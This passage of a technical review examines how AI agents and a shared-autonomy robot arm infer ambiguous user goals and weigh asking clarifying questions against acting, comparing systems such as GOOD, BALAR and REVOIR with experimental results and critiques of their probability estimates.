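The scores can also rise without new evidence. The pseudocode appears to carry points over between rounds, so repeating a comparison makes the agent more certain even if the user has said nothing relevant. Bayes' rule would leave the probabilities unchanged until new evidence arrived.

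This matters less when the lists are compatible. If six lists for a cake all include flour, an agent that buys flour is right under any of them. It matters more when the agent is deciding whether to delete records, because a score of 0.875 doesn't mean a 12.5% risk of error.

An earlier version of GOOD did use Bayes' rule. In *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) asked a language model to play a person with a particular goal, then measured how likely the model was to say the user's actual words in that role. "I'd like something sweet" is more probable from someone who wants cocoa than from someone who wants noodles. This gives the likelihood used in Bayes' rule, but it requires a model that provides the probability of any given text. Pairwise comparison requires only a written reply, so it also works with closed models.

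The method was tested on multiple-choice questions, with 20 candidate goals that were rewordings of the answer options. Llama 3 8B matched the text of the correct option to one of its rewordings 94.4% of the time, compared with 88.3% for the larger 70B model. This tests paraphrase recognition, which is easier than working out what an ambiguous request means.

### Shopping carts and household robots

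Ma and colleagues compared two versions of GOOD with an agent that simply read the whole conversation before acting. One version used pairwise scores. The other asked a model directly for the most likely list and for lists to remove. GPT-4o-mini played the users, each with a written profile. One was allergic to dairy and loved vegan carrot cake, and another chose dinner by tarot reading. There were ten profiles for grocery shopping and four for a simulated household robot, with six runs of each. GPT-4.1-mini judged the results, which appear here as percentages with the average length of a run:

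| Agent | Model | Grocery score | Minutes | Robot score | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | GPT-4.1-mini | 75.5 | 4 | 31.5 | 4 |
| GOOD, pairwise | GPT-4.1-mini | 80.4 | 6 | 66.4 | 14 |
| GOOD, direct prompt | GPT-4.1-mini | 84.1 | 8 | 54.0 | 17 |
| Whole conversation | o4-mini | 78.3 | 4 | 44.6 | 4 |
| GOOD, pairwise | o4-mini | 82.7 | 10 | 69.2 | 19 |
| GOOD, direct prompt | o4-mini | 78.3 | 43 | 66.8 | 54 |

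Tracking goals helped most with the robot. The agent without a list often talked for a long time, then repeated useless actions or got stuck. It is less clear that pairwise scoring helped. With GPT-4.1-mini, it did better than direct prompting with the robot but worse on groceries.

Human raters judged half of the GPT-4.1-mini runs and rated the two versions of GOOD almost equally. On groceries, they gave pairwise scoring 74.8 and direct prompting 76.8. On the robot, they gave 63.5 and 61.9. The model judge gave the same robot runs 75.9 for pairwise scoring and 48.1 for direct prompting, so much of the apparent advantage of pairwise scoring there may come from the judge. The paper reports correlations of 0.99 and 0.85 between human and model ratings, but each matches a calculation from only three averages, one per agent.

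The human raters preferred both versions of GOOD to the agent without a list, which scored 65.1 on groceries and 43.8 on the robot. In Ma and colleagues' earlier experiments, GOOD used Bayes' rule, but human raters found no significant advantage over an agent that read the full conversation. The two sets of experiments used different models and tasks, so they don't show which method of inference is better.

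### Breaking a headache into dimensions

Before asking the user anything, BALAR (Bayesian Agentic Loop for Active Reasoning) starts by having a language model propose *dimensions*, points on which the possible explanations differ. In an example from Echarghaoui and colleagues, a patient writes, "I've been having headaches lately. What could I do?" The dimensions are vascular involvement (vascular or non-vascular) and trigger pattern (episodic, chronic or acute), which give six combinations.

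The model then labels each value "likely", "neutral" or "unlikely", and BALAR converts the labels to weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. "Vascular" is neutral and "non-vascular" is likely, so their probabilities are 0.5/1.3 = 38% and 0.8/1.3 = 62%. "Episodic" gets 53%, "chronic" 33% and "acute" 13%. BALAR initially treats the dimensions as independent, so it multiplies their probabilities. This gives about 20% for "vascular and episodic", although the illustration uses 19%.

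Next, the model writes a bank of questions without medical jargon, each with a short list of possible answers. It also estimates the probability of each answer under each value. In the example, the estimated probability of answering "yes, definitely" to one question is 0.72 for a patient with a vascular headache and 0.08 for a patient with a non-vascular headache.

The patient replies in free text without seeing the answer options. The model interprets the reply as 91% "yes, definitely", 7% the next option and 2% the last. This update raises "vascular and episodic" to 59%. BALAR later adds a third dimension, apparently whether the patient has an aura (a disturbance of vision or sensation that can accompany a migraine), and the final diagnosis is migraine without aura.

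Evidence had less effect in the experiments than in this illustration. With weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 and three possible answers, no answer can have a probability above 0.67. If there is only one dimension, even the clearest reply can multiply the odds of one value against another by at most 2.25. This may help explain why BALAR asked an average of about 21 questions per patient, out of a maximum of 25.

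Unlike GOOD's scores, BALAR's probabilities add up to one and follow Bayes' rule, but they still depend on the model's guesses. When GPT-5-nano labelled a sample of the same cases, it agreed with the original model on 79% of the labels for patients' replies but only 44% of the labels for how probable each answer was.

### Choosing the next question

BALAR asks the question with the highest *mutual information*, the amount by which it expects the answer to reduce uncertainty:

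expected gain = H(now) − Σ p(answer) × H(after that answer)

H is *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one combination is certain and highest when all are equally probable. If an agent gives equal probability to four interpretations of "clean up the customer table": reformat, merge, do both, or delete inactive customers, the entropy is 2 bits. Asking whether duplicates are a problem would split the interpretations evenly and reduce the entropy by 1 bit if the answer is reliable. Asking whether to delete inactive customers would separate one interpretation from the other three and reduce the entropy by 0.81 bits on average. BALAR would therefore ask about duplicates, even though a wrong deletion could do more damage. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' assistant instead chooses questions by their expected effect on the outcome.

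Choosing the best next question at each step isn't always the best overall plan. Echarghaoui and colleagues prove that this method achieves at least 63% of the expected gain from the best fixed set of the same number of questions. The proof assumes that the question bank doesn't change and that the answers are independent once the user's situation is known.

BALAR stops when one answer to the original problem reaches a set probability, either 70% or 90%. If the problem has no list of possible answers, it stops when enough of the dimensions are settled. The model then receives the most probable combination and the whole conversation in a final call, and writes the answer.

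### Adding a dimension

BALAR adds a dimension when its remaining questions seem unable to resolve its uncertainty in time. It multiplies the gain from the best available question by the number of rounds left, then compares the result with the remaining uncertainty. If the uncertainty is greater, or if no questions are left, the model proposes a new dimension and writes up to four more questions.

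When BALAR adds a dimension, it divides each existing probability among the new dimension's values. If "vascular and episodic" has 59% and the new dimension has two equally probable values, each resulting combination gets 29.5%. The Hidden Information State system split its partitions in much the same way.

The rule can expand too late because it counts rounds instead of questions, and BALAR allows 100 rounds but only 25 questions. At the start of the headache example, BALAR needs to remove about 1.7 bits of uncertainty to become 90% sure. If the best question would gain 0.02 bits, the rule projects a total gain of almost 2 bits and keeps the current dimensions, even though 25 such questions would gain only 0.5 bits.

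In practice, BALAR seems to expand mainly because it runs out of questions. In the medical test, it started with two questions and could add four at a time, so it needed six expansions to ask 25 questions. It usually made between five and eight. In a detective test, where it could ask up to five suspects ten questions each, it rarely expanded.

### Detective cases, puzzles and diagnoses

Echarghaoui and colleagues tested BALAR on 100 murder cases, 100 puzzles that allowed only yes/no questions, and 140 medical cases. With Qwen2.5-32B, its relative gains over the best competing method were 14.6%, 38.5% and 30.5% respectively. BALAR got 73.6% of the medical cases right, which implies about 56% for the best competitor. It solved 47% of the murder cases, against an implied 41%, a difference of six cases that could easily be due to chance.

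These scores also come from the settings that worked best on the test cases. When Echarghaoui and colleagues chose BALAR's settings on half the cases and tested it on the other half, it beat the best competitor in four of six comparisons across two models. The competitors still had an advantage, because their settings were chosen using all the test cases.

To find out which parts mattered, they changed one at a time on the medical cases, with a limit of ten questions:

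| Version | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Full BALAR | 95 of 140 (67.9%) |
| Language model chooses the questions | 86 of 140 (61.4%) |
| No new dimensions | 82 of 140 (58.6%) |
| Random questions from the bank | 73 of 140 (52.1%) |

The 22-case gap between full BALAR and random questions is good evidence that the choice of question matters. The nine-case gap between choosing questions by mutual information and letting the model choose is much weaker evidence, because each percentage has a standard error of about four points. Without expansion, BALAR got 13 fewer cases right, even though the initial bank held ten questions, so new dimensions probably do more than supply extra questions.

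BALAR's belief was often wrong. Another model used each patient's full record to identify the important dimensions of the case. After 25 questions, BALAR had asked about 98% of these dimensions but had the right value for only 62%, and it had every value right in 28% of cases. The final model call also read the conversation, so it could often compensate for these errors. It gave the correct diagnosis in 73.6% of cases, compared with 62.9% for the most probable diagnosis under BALAR's belief.

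In the murder cases, BALAR's belief favoured the right suspect 63% of the time, but its final answer named the right suspect only 47% of the time. An agent can lose the benefit of a useful belief if the model that acts on it reaches a different conclusion.

BALAR's questions may contribute more to its accuracy than the full set of probabilities does. Echarghaoui and colleagues trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, to imitate those questions and to note one value and a confidence label for each dimension, without keeping probabilities for the other combinations. When Qwen2.5-32B read the resulting conversations and made the diagnosis, accuracy was 67.5% before training and 75.6% after further training that rewarded informative questions. The second figure is about the same as BALAR's 73.6%, although the smaller model always asked 25 questions.

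### When the right goal is missing

Suppose the employee wants to remove test accounts from the customer table, and the agent hasn't thought of this. GOOD may well add this goal later, because the model proposes new lists after every exchange, even when the current ones fit. If the employee mentions fake names, "remove test accounts" can appear on the next list. GOOD also always keeps a placeholder for "something else", which the model can choose when every other list looks unlikely.

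In Ma and colleagues' earlier version, the agent used a similar placeholder, representing a person with no stated goal, to decide when to propose goals. If the user asked for "something refreshing" and the agent's list contained only cocoa and noodles, a person with no stated goal would be more likely to say this than someone who wanted either item, so the agent would propose new goals. A robot arm can check joystick movements in a similar way.

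BALAR has no such placeholder. If its dimension for the type of clean-up contains only "reformat", "merge" and "delete inactive customers", the model has to match a remark about fake names to answers written for those three values. If the remark seems to support deleting inactive customers, BALAR may assign that value a high probability and stop asking questions. High uncertainty can trigger an expansion, but a confident mistake does not. Expansion also leaves the values of existing dimensions unchanged, so "remove test accounts" would have to be added in a new dimension. Otherwise, only the final model call, which reads the conversation, could identify that goal.

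BALAR is better at keeping the possibilities it has already listed. It never deletes a combination, and since even "unlikely" has a weight of 0.2, no reply can reduce a probability to zero. If a dimension has two values and one has fallen to 1%, six replies of the clearest kind would bring it back above 50%. However, BALAR asks each question only once, so it would need six different questions about that dimension.

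In the main experiments, GOOD deleted any list with seven or more loss points, which takes four outright defeats. A later version lowered the limit to five. The settings suggest that the limit ignores wins, in which case a list that beats most of its rivals can still be deleted. The model can propose a deleted list again from the conversation, but nothing ensures that it will, and the list would return with a score of 0.5 and have to win its comparisons again.

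## An assistant that weighs asking against acting

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built REVOIR (Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning), an assistant that, unlike BALAR, estimates how much the answer to a question would improve its action. Its options also include acting at once and letting the user correct the result.

### How REVOIR reaches a decision

In the question-answering version, one language model does every step, with a different prompt for each:

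1. It lists five interpretations of the request. It sees its previous list and can keep, refine or drop entries. The prompt tells it to merge two interpretations if the same answer would satisfy both.
2. It scores each interpretation from 0 to 10 for consistency with the conversation. REVOIR divides each score by the total, which gives weights that add up to one.
3. It drafts an answer and scores the draft against each interpretation.
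4. It writes five candidate questions. For each question, it plays a user who holds each interpretation in turn and writes that user's reply. It then works out the new weights, drafts a new answer and scores it.
5. REVOIR asks the best question if the expected improvement is greater than the cost. Otherwise it gives its answer.

REVOIR recalculates the weights from the whole conversation at every turn. If the model drops an interpretation and later proposes it again, REVOIR, unlike GOOD, scores it on all the evidence.

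### What a question is worth

Let wₙ be the weight of interpretation θₙ, and let G(a, θₙ) be the reward for action a if the user meant θₙ. C is the cost of a message or action. If the conversation ends when the agent acts, the two options are worth

value of acting = maxₐ [ Σₙ wₙ G(a, θₙ) − C(a) ]

value of asking q = Σ p(answer) × [ value of acting after that answer − C(answer) ] − C(q)

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write the same comparison more simply. If V is the expected reward of the best action under a given belief, the value of information is

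VoI(q) = Σ p(answer) × V(belief after that answer) − V(belief now)

and the agent asks if this exceeds the cost of the question. An agent that updates correctly never expects to lose by learning more, because it can always ignore the answer. But the value is zero if the same action would be best after every possible answer. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) uses a closely related quantity to model when people ask for clarification: how much they risk losing by acting now, compared with acting on full information.

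Suppose the agent knows that the employee wants all the phone numbers in one format, but the international and national formats are equally probable. An employee who wanted the national format would find the international one almost as good, because other programs can convert it easily.

| Action | Reward if the user wants international | Reward if the user wants national | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
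| Use international format | 1 | 0.95 | 0.975 |
| Use national format | 0.6 | 1 | 0.80 |

Asking would remove all the uncertainty, which is 1 bit, and raise the expected reward from 0.975 to 1. If the penalty for asking is 0.05, it exceeds the gain of 0.025, so the agent should use the international format without asking.

Now suppose the agent gives "merge duplicates" a probability of 0.9 and "delete inactive customers" 0.1, and the wrong choice earns no reward. The uncertainty is lower, at 0.47 bits, but a reliable answer would raise the expected reward from 0.9 to 1. Asking is worthwhile because this gain of 0.1 is larger than the 0.05 that asking subtracts.

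An agent that ranked questions by information gain would prefer the question about phone numbers. If it instead asked whenever its uncertainty exceeded half a bit, it would get both decisions wrong.

### When the user can correct the result

If the conversation continues after the agent acts, a correction also provides evidence. REVOIR adds its expected value to the value of acting:

value of acting ≈ value of acting once + (1 − largest weight) × Σₙ wₙ × [ value of acting after correction n − C(correction n) ]

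Here correction n is what the model expects a user with interpretation n to say. The factor in round brackets is a rough estimate of the chance that the user will object.

In the merge-or-delete example, suppose a correction subtracts 0.05 from the value of the outcome and fully reveals what the user wants. Acting is then worth 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.995, while asking is worth 0.95. The agent should merge the duplicates and see whether the employee objects.

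That would be reasonable for a draft, but not for a change to the live table. If a wrong merge did damage worth 1, the value of acting would fall to 0.895, and the agent should ask. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' general theory accounts for the harm a wrong action does, but their question-answering experiment penalized only the words used. An agent that edits a database would also need to estimate the damage from a wrong edit.

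### Ambiguous questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions. For example, "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th Street?" could refer to the 1947 film, the 1994 remake or a television version. GPT-4o-mini simulated a user with one meaning in mind and graded the final answer from 0 to 1. The test set had 380 cases from 200 questions.

Each agent could ask up to ten questions. In one version of the experiment, its first answer ended the conversation. In the other, the simulated user could reject up to five answers, each time explaining what they had meant.

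REVOIR and a variant that maximised information gain had word budgets for the agent's and the user's messages. A message within its budget was free, and the cost rose to 1 at twice the budget. The other methods included a rule that asked until uncertainty fell below a tuned threshold, and ReAct, a common prompting method in which the model writes a short thought and then asks or answers. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, where "clarifications" means questions plus corrections:

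| Method (agent and user word budgets) | Questions, no corrections | Score | Clarifications, with corrections | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
| ReAct | 3.80 | 0.541 | 5.09 | 0.568 |
| Uncertainty threshold | 3.86 | 0.522 | 11.86 | 0.541 |
| Information gain (200, 100) | 5.32 | 0.540 | 6.91 | 0.577 |
| REVOIR (100, 50) | 1.94 | 0.537 | 2.24 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR (200, 100) | 3.95 | 0.544 | 3.07 | 0.562 |
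| REVOIR (400, 200) | 5.57 | 0.553 | 3.85 | 0.562 |

A version of the model that was given the correct answer and only had to rephrase it scored 0.619, so direct answers left little room for improvement.

Without corrections, REVOIR was hardly better than ReAct when both asked about four questions. Its advantage was clearer with corrections, when it matched ReAct's score to within 0.01 with about half the clarifications. When REVOIR could expect corrections, it asked fewer questions at every budget, and its total number of clarifications fell at all but the smallest. Every other interactive method needed more clarifications in total.

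With GPT-5.4-mini and no corrections, the threshold and information-gain methods came close to REVOIR's score but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. REVOIR scored higher than every version of ReAct.

#### Tokens used

REVOIR saves the user's time by doing more computation. On Llama-3.1-8B without corrections, it used between 10,600 and 21,500 tokens per conversation, depending on the budget, compared with 2,600 for ReAct. Another method sampled 20 ReAct responses at each step and chose among them by vote and then with a judge. It scored 0.564, higher than REVOIR at any budget, but used 73,900 tokens.

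REVOIR's token counts look low for the procedure described. With five questions and five interpretations, the procedure simulates 25 replies per decision and scores all five interpretations after each reply, which makes 125 scores. The scoring instructions are about 150 words long, so sending them 125 times would take more input than REVOIR's smallest reported total for a whole conversation. The counts may leave out some planning calls, or the program may use shortcuts.

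#### Answers that cover several meanings

Unexpectedly, when Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite used more than minimal reasoning, its direct answers beat every interactive method, including REVOIR. When asked who played Santa, for example, it listed the actors from several versions, so its answers usually included the meaning the user intended. The grading did not penalise long answers.

An assistant can cover several interpretations at once instead of asking, if the responses are short and harmless. Someone who wants the name of one actor can skip three others, but an agent can't merge, reformat and delete records in the same table to cover every meaning of "clean up".

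### Reasoning effort and the number of questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also ran ReAct on GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the low setting, the agent asked for very few clarifications, and its scores did not improve steadily. Other reasoning models showed a similar pattern. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the models used the extra tokens to write a better answer rather than to check their interpretation of the question.

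Other studies don't show that reasoning has a consistent effect on how often models ask questions. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, tested three models with reasoning on and off, partly on questions from CondAmbigQA. With reasoning on, the average number of turns fell from 1.39 to 1.15 for Grok 4.1 Fast and from 1.16 to 1.06 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, but rose from 0.96 to 1.07 for Qwen 3.5 Flash. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025), which compares people with language models, found that models designed for reasoning asked more often. So reasoning can't be relied on to make an agent ask when it should.

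### Preparing breakfast for someone with unknown preferences

The second experiment used ADAPT, a text simulation in which an agent prepares breakfast for a user with hidden preferences, such as "use non-dairy milk" or "serve beverages first". It has eight tasks and 16 simulated users. The score is the percentage of the user's preferences that the finished breakfast satisfies.

To estimate the value of acting, REVOIR had the model write a full plan, predict the final state of the kitchen and check which preferences the result would satisfy. REVOIR asked all its questions before starting to cook, whereas the competing methods could also ask while cooking. All methods used Llama-3.1-70B.

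Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tried two kinds of belief. A *joint* belief consists of six complete preference profiles, each with a weight. A *factored* belief splits the preferences into 16 yes/no statements, each with its own probability. The agent stores only 16 numbers to cover the 65,536 possible combinations of these statements.

The table shows the average percentage of preferences satisfied. Each test held out four of the 16 users as "new users." REVOIR's results are for the version that updated its weights after each message instead of rescoring the whole conversation.

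| Method | Familiar users | New users | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 27.5 | 28.6 | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.1 | 36.8 | 2.3–2.4 |
| Fine-tuned policy | 44.1 | 42.9 | 9.5–9.8 |
| Always asks | 52.1 | 50.8 | 22.2–22.4 |
| REVOIR, joint belief, no examples | 35.0 | 33.0 | 2.0–2.3 |
| REVOIR, factored belief, no examples | 51.5 | 49.5 | 2.0–2.2 |
| REVOIR, joint belief, with examples | 49.5 | 50.2 | 2.4 |
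| REVOIR, factored belief, with examples | 58.8 | 56.0 | 2.0–2.1 |
| Knows the preferences | 65.5 | 65.5 | 0 |

The best version of REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences, compared with 43% to 44% for the fine-tuned policy, and asked about a fifth as many questions. The comparison is fairer for new users, because both systems already had information about the familiar ones. REVOIR's prompt used the familiar users' true preference profiles as examples, so it included the right profile for each of them among the others, and the fine-tuned policy had learned from the same users.

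The decision rule alone doesn't explain the improvement. With a joint belief and no examples, REVOIR did no better than ReAct and asked about as many questions. Splitting the belief raised its score by about 16 points, with almost no change in the number of questions. With examples in the prompt, the gain was 9 points for familiar users and 6 for new ones, though the result for new users varied a lot between tests.

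With a joint belief, an answer about one thing can change the agent's view of something unrelated. If the user says they take coffee without milk, the agent gives more weight to whole profiles that fit the remark, so its estimate of their toast preferences may change too. With a factored belief, the agent can update its estimate for coffee and leave toast alone. Trackers similarly use clusters to separate independent uncertainties. For the customer table, an agent could keep separate probabilities for reformatting, merging and deleting instead of weighing all eight combinations.

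The disadvantage of using separate probabilities is that preferences are often related. Someone who avoids milk because they are vegan will also avoid butter. REVOIR may recover some of these connections, because the model scores "avoids butter" against the whole conversation, including the remark about milk, but nothing ensures that the separate probabilities are consistent.

REVOIR may also have stopped asking too early. The penalty for each question was only 0.0005, so 20 more would have been equivalent to losing one percentage point. An agent given the preferences did 7 to 9 points better than REVOIR's best version, which suggests that REVOIR still lacked some useful information. But more questions might not have closed the gap, because the agent that always asked scored lower.

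### Uncertainty thresholds

A simpler agent can ask questions until its confidence reaches a set level. Dong and colleagues compared this approach with value of information in guessing games, flight recommendations and online shopping. In the guessing games, correctly guessing an animal earned 1 point and a correct medical diagnosis earned 10. The penalty per question was the same, but the value-of-information agent asked more questions before making a diagnosis because a mistake would lose more points. A fixed confidence threshold doesn't account for that difference.

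The value-of-information agent did at least as well as the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. On the guessing games with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it scored 5.01 against 3.65 when the penalty for each question was 0.05. At a penalty of 0.10, it scored 1.38, compared with 2.28 for an agent using a confidence threshold. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked would have scored 0. An agent with accurate estimates shouldn't lose on average by having the option to ask, so the negative score suggests that this one overestimated how much the answers would help.

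*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) uses a threshold without listing interpretations. At each step, the agent scores its confidence in its next action and how much the request leaves unspecified. The second score runs from 0, when the request is fully specified, to 1, when crucial details are missing. The agent must ask for clarification if this score reaches 0.5.

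Keeping the two numbers separate is useful because low confidence can have different causes. An agent may be unsure because the task is hard even though the instruction is clear, and in that case asking the user wouldn't help.

Matsnev tested this on five models, with half the tasks deliberately left incomplete. The F1 score measures how well an agent identifies incomplete requests, and it falls when the agent misses one or asks an unnecessary question. On household tasks, the method's average F1 was 0.68, 73% higher than that of an agent reporting only its confidence in each action and 36% higher than that of one that also kept its past confidence reports in memory. Results were weaker for some models on shopping tasks, where GPT-5.1 asked for clarification on only 10.5% of incomplete requests.

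The method takes little extra compute, because the model outputs both numbers in the same response as its action. But the extra instructions seem to interfere with the task. Average task success across all the benchmarks fell from 28.6% with a single confidence score to 27.0% with both numbers. The threshold also needs tuning for each model. On household tasks, raising it from 0.5 to 0.75 cut the share of incomplete requests that GPT-5.1 detected from 48.4% to 3.7%, but improved DeepSeek-v3.2's F1 from 0.72 to 0.88.

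The agent can infer from a high number that something is missing, but not which question to ask or whether the answer would matter. In Matsnev's tests, the agent received the complete instruction as soon as it correctly reported a gap, so it didn't need to ask a specific question, but an agent working with a real employee would have to.

### Weights that are not probabilities

The quality of REVOIR's decisions depends on the weights it gives the interpretations, which start as a model's scores out of 10. The scoring prompt defines 10 as strongly consistent with the conversation and 5 as neutral. If one interpretation scores 10 and the other four score 5, dividing each score by the total gives the leading interpretation a weight of 33%. But Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also describe the scores as a kind of log-likelihood. If REVOIR treated them as natural logarithms, the same scores would give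 the leading interpretation a weight of 97%, and the estimated chance of a correction would fall from 67% to 3%.

The scores also measure how well an interpretation fits the conversation, not how probable it is. An unusual meaning of "clean up" might fit everything the employee has said as well as the usual one. Bayes' rule would give the usual meaning more weight from the start, but a consistency score may not.

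Nguyen-Hien and colleagues avoided the probabilities that a language model assigns to text because typos and sentence length can affect them even when the meaning doesn't change. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses a similar score from 0 to 10 for how typical the evidence looks under each hypothesis. It uses these scores in place of likelihoods and can reduce the effect of each one to prevent overconfidence in the agent.

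Small errors in the probabilities can change the decision. In the merge-or-delete example, a probability of 0.1 for deletion makes the answer worth 0.1, so the agent should ask. If the true probability were 0.03, the answer would be worth only 0.03, too little to justify asking. Dong and colleagues found that models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for guessing animals but less so for medical diagnoses, where mistakes matter more.

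Better models may solve part of this problem. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found in *From Prompts to Posteriors* that language models generally broke Bayes' rule when they updated beliefs during a conversation, but did far better when they could reason and run code. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran REVOIR on GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning turned off. However, one of the main tests in *From Prompts to Posteriors* specified the probabilities linking evidence to each hypothesis. An agent with an ambiguous instruction has to estimate those probabilities itself, and accurate arithmetic can't correct a bad estimate.

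### Planning beyond one question

REVOIR considers what it would do after one answer, but not what it might ask next, so it can miss questions that are useful only in combination.

Suppose leaving duplicates for a person to review is worth 0.6, and merging them automatically is worth 1 if email addresses identify customers reliably and customer numbers are allowed to change, but 0 otherwise. Each condition has an independent probability of 0.5. If the agent learns that one is true, automatic merging is still worth only 0.5, so it would choose the review whatever the answer. Considered one at a time, neither question is worth asking. But if the agent could ask both, the expected reward would rise to 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.70. Subtracting 0.02 for each question would leave 0.66, which is still more than the 0.6 for choosing the review without asking.

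In the household experiment, REVOIR also had to ask all its questions before it began to act, which suits questions about the overall goal. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, gave agents missing information at different points in a task and measured how often at least one of three attempts succeeded. On one set of tool-use tasks, the rate was 78% if the agent learned the missing part of the goal a tenth of the way through, 50% at three tenths and 39% at seven tenths, compared with 40% if it never learned it.

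Supplying missing information about inputs, such as which file to use, remained useful until about halfway through the task. The agent may also not realize that a question matters until it has started working. REVOIR would need a way to estimate the value of checking the table as well as the value of asking the user.

#### Simulated and real users

All of REVOIR's conversations were with simulated users. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues asked people to read some of the question-answering conversations and judge whether the final answer would have satisfied them. People agreed with 64 of the simulator's 71 acceptances but only 8 of its 18 rejections. In most of the other 10, they accepted an answer that conflicted with the intended meaning. Real users might therefore correct the agent less often than the simulator did, which would make acting first less informative than it appeared.

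When the simulated user brushed off a fifth of the clarification requests with replies such as "Just go with your best guess", REVOIR still had the highest score on both Llama models if its first answer was final. Ta and colleagues found that users who contradict themselves can cause more trouble for ordinary models. With such users, Qwen 3.5 Flash took 2.33 turns instead of 1.07 but identified the right meaning less often, 67% of the time instead of 71%.

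*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) reports a test with human participants of an assistant trained to ask better questions. The trained assistant produced results closer to the target than the untrained version did and used 1,420 fewer tokens per round. Training may therefore be an alternative to simulating every reply during the conversation, although the fine-tuned policy in the breakfast experiment shows that training doesn't always produce the better assistant.

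## A robot arm that tracks what its operator is trying to do

The assistants described so far learn what a user wants mainly from messages. In September 2026, Fu, Xu, Iyer-Singh and colleagues presented a robot arm that learns what its operator wants from joystick movements. A language model lists the operator's possible goals, and each movement changes the weights of those goals. This system is the most like a radar tracker of the recent ones because evidence arrives continuously and the robot never has to ask a question.

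Steering a robot arm by joystick is slow. As Javdani, Admoni and colleagues explain in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017), an arm can move in six ways (three for position and three for angle), but a typical joystick controls only two at a time, so the operator has to keep switching modes. In *shared autonomy*, the robot adds its own movements, and it needs some idea of the operator's goal to do this usefully.

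### Proposing goals

A program turns the camera image into a written description of the scene. The language model receives this description and a history of the goals the operator has completed or rejected, then proposes a possible next goal in a fixed form, such as Open (Oven). Many requests run in parallel, each producing an independent proposal. The model then groups proposals that have the same action and object, much as a tracker merges near-identical hypotheses.

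The system decides when it has enough proposals with a formula that I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea attributed to Alan Turing:

coverage = 1 − f₁ / n

Here n is the number of proposals so far, and f₁ is the number of goals that have come up exactly once. Coverage is the estimated chance that the next proposal will repeat a goal already seen. If many goals have come up only once, there are probably others that haven't come up yet.

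Suppose 20 proposals contain "open the oven" nine times, "pick up the mug" six times, "close the drawer" four times and "wipe the table" once. Coverage is 1 − 1/20 = 0.95, the level at which the system stops. It drops the goal that came up once and uses the other counts as starting weights, giving 47% to the oven, 32% to the mug and 21% to the drawer.

The rule can stop too soon. If the first two proposals are both "open the oven", no goal has come up exactly once, so the estimated coverage is already 100%. The program would then continue with a single goal unless it sets a minimum number of proposals. With the frequencies in the example, two random proposals match about a third of the time. *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026) also warns of early stopping, because the estimate varies a lot in small samples. An error bound in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*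 (2025) guarantees nothing for 20 proposals and requires about 10,000 to guarantee an error of at most five percentage points with 95% confidence. Actual errors are usually much smaller than such a bound.

Unusual goals are also likely to be missing from the list. If the model proposes a goal 5% of the time, there is a 74% chance that it comes up at most once in 20 proposals and is therefore left out.

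Coverage also reflects only the goals the model tends to propose. If the operator wants to turn the mug upside down and the model never proposes that, coverage can be 100% even though the right goal is missing.

### Joystick movements as evidence

For every goal on the list, the system works out how the robot would move if it were pursuing that goal. It then compares this movement with the operator's, averaged over one second:

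P(movement | goal) ∝ exp[ β × (similarity + 1) ]

The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two movements. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The constant β sets how much each movement counts. As in a tracker, every hypothesis makes a prediction, and those that predict well gain weight.

The robot's movement can be more complex than a straight line. For the oven, the robot would line up the gripper with the door and then pull. If the robot has no skill for a goal, the system assumes a straight line to the object.

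Suppose β is 1 and the operator pushes the joystick steadily towards the mug:

| Goal | Similarity | Starting weight | After one update | After four updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the oven | 0.5 | 47% | 44% | 17% |
| Pick up the mug | 1 | 32% | 49% | 83% |
| Close the drawer | −0.5 | 21% | 7% | 0.1% |

The system probably becomes more confident than it should. If it updates ten times a second, each one-second average shares nine tenths of its data with the one before it, but the formula treats each average as new evidence and so counts one steady push many times.

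#### The cap on any one weight

No goal's weight can rise above 0.95, which limits the damage from overconfidence. Suppose the mug is at this cap and the oven is at 5%, and the operator now pushes towards the oven and directly away from the mug. With β at 1, one update lowers the mug to 72%, and after three the oven is at the cap. Without the cap, the mug might have reached 99.9999%, and bringing it below 80% would take seven updates.

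The cap doesn't protect every alternative, because all the goals other than the most likely one share the remaining 5%. One of them can hold nearly all of it while the others fall close to zero.

#### Helping and handing back control

The operator has full control until one goal's weight exceeds 0.8. The robot then mixes its own movement for that goal into the operator's command, with a share of 0.1. Fu and colleagues kept this share low so that the operator can always override the robot. Only the operator opens and closes the gripper.

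If the operator's movement has a negative similarity to the robot's movement for every goal, the robot stops helping. Either the right goal is missing or the robot is pursuing it in the wrong way. The model also receives the result that no goal fitted, which can influence its next proposals.

This check catches only movements more than 90 degrees away from all the predictions. If the operator is reaching for a spoon next to the mug, and the spoon is not on the robot's list of goals, the movement fits "pick up the mug" almost perfectly. The robot's confidence in the wrong goal will grow until the two paths separate. Because the robot has only a tenth of the control, the operator can easily correct this mistake.

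### Slow proposals and fast updates

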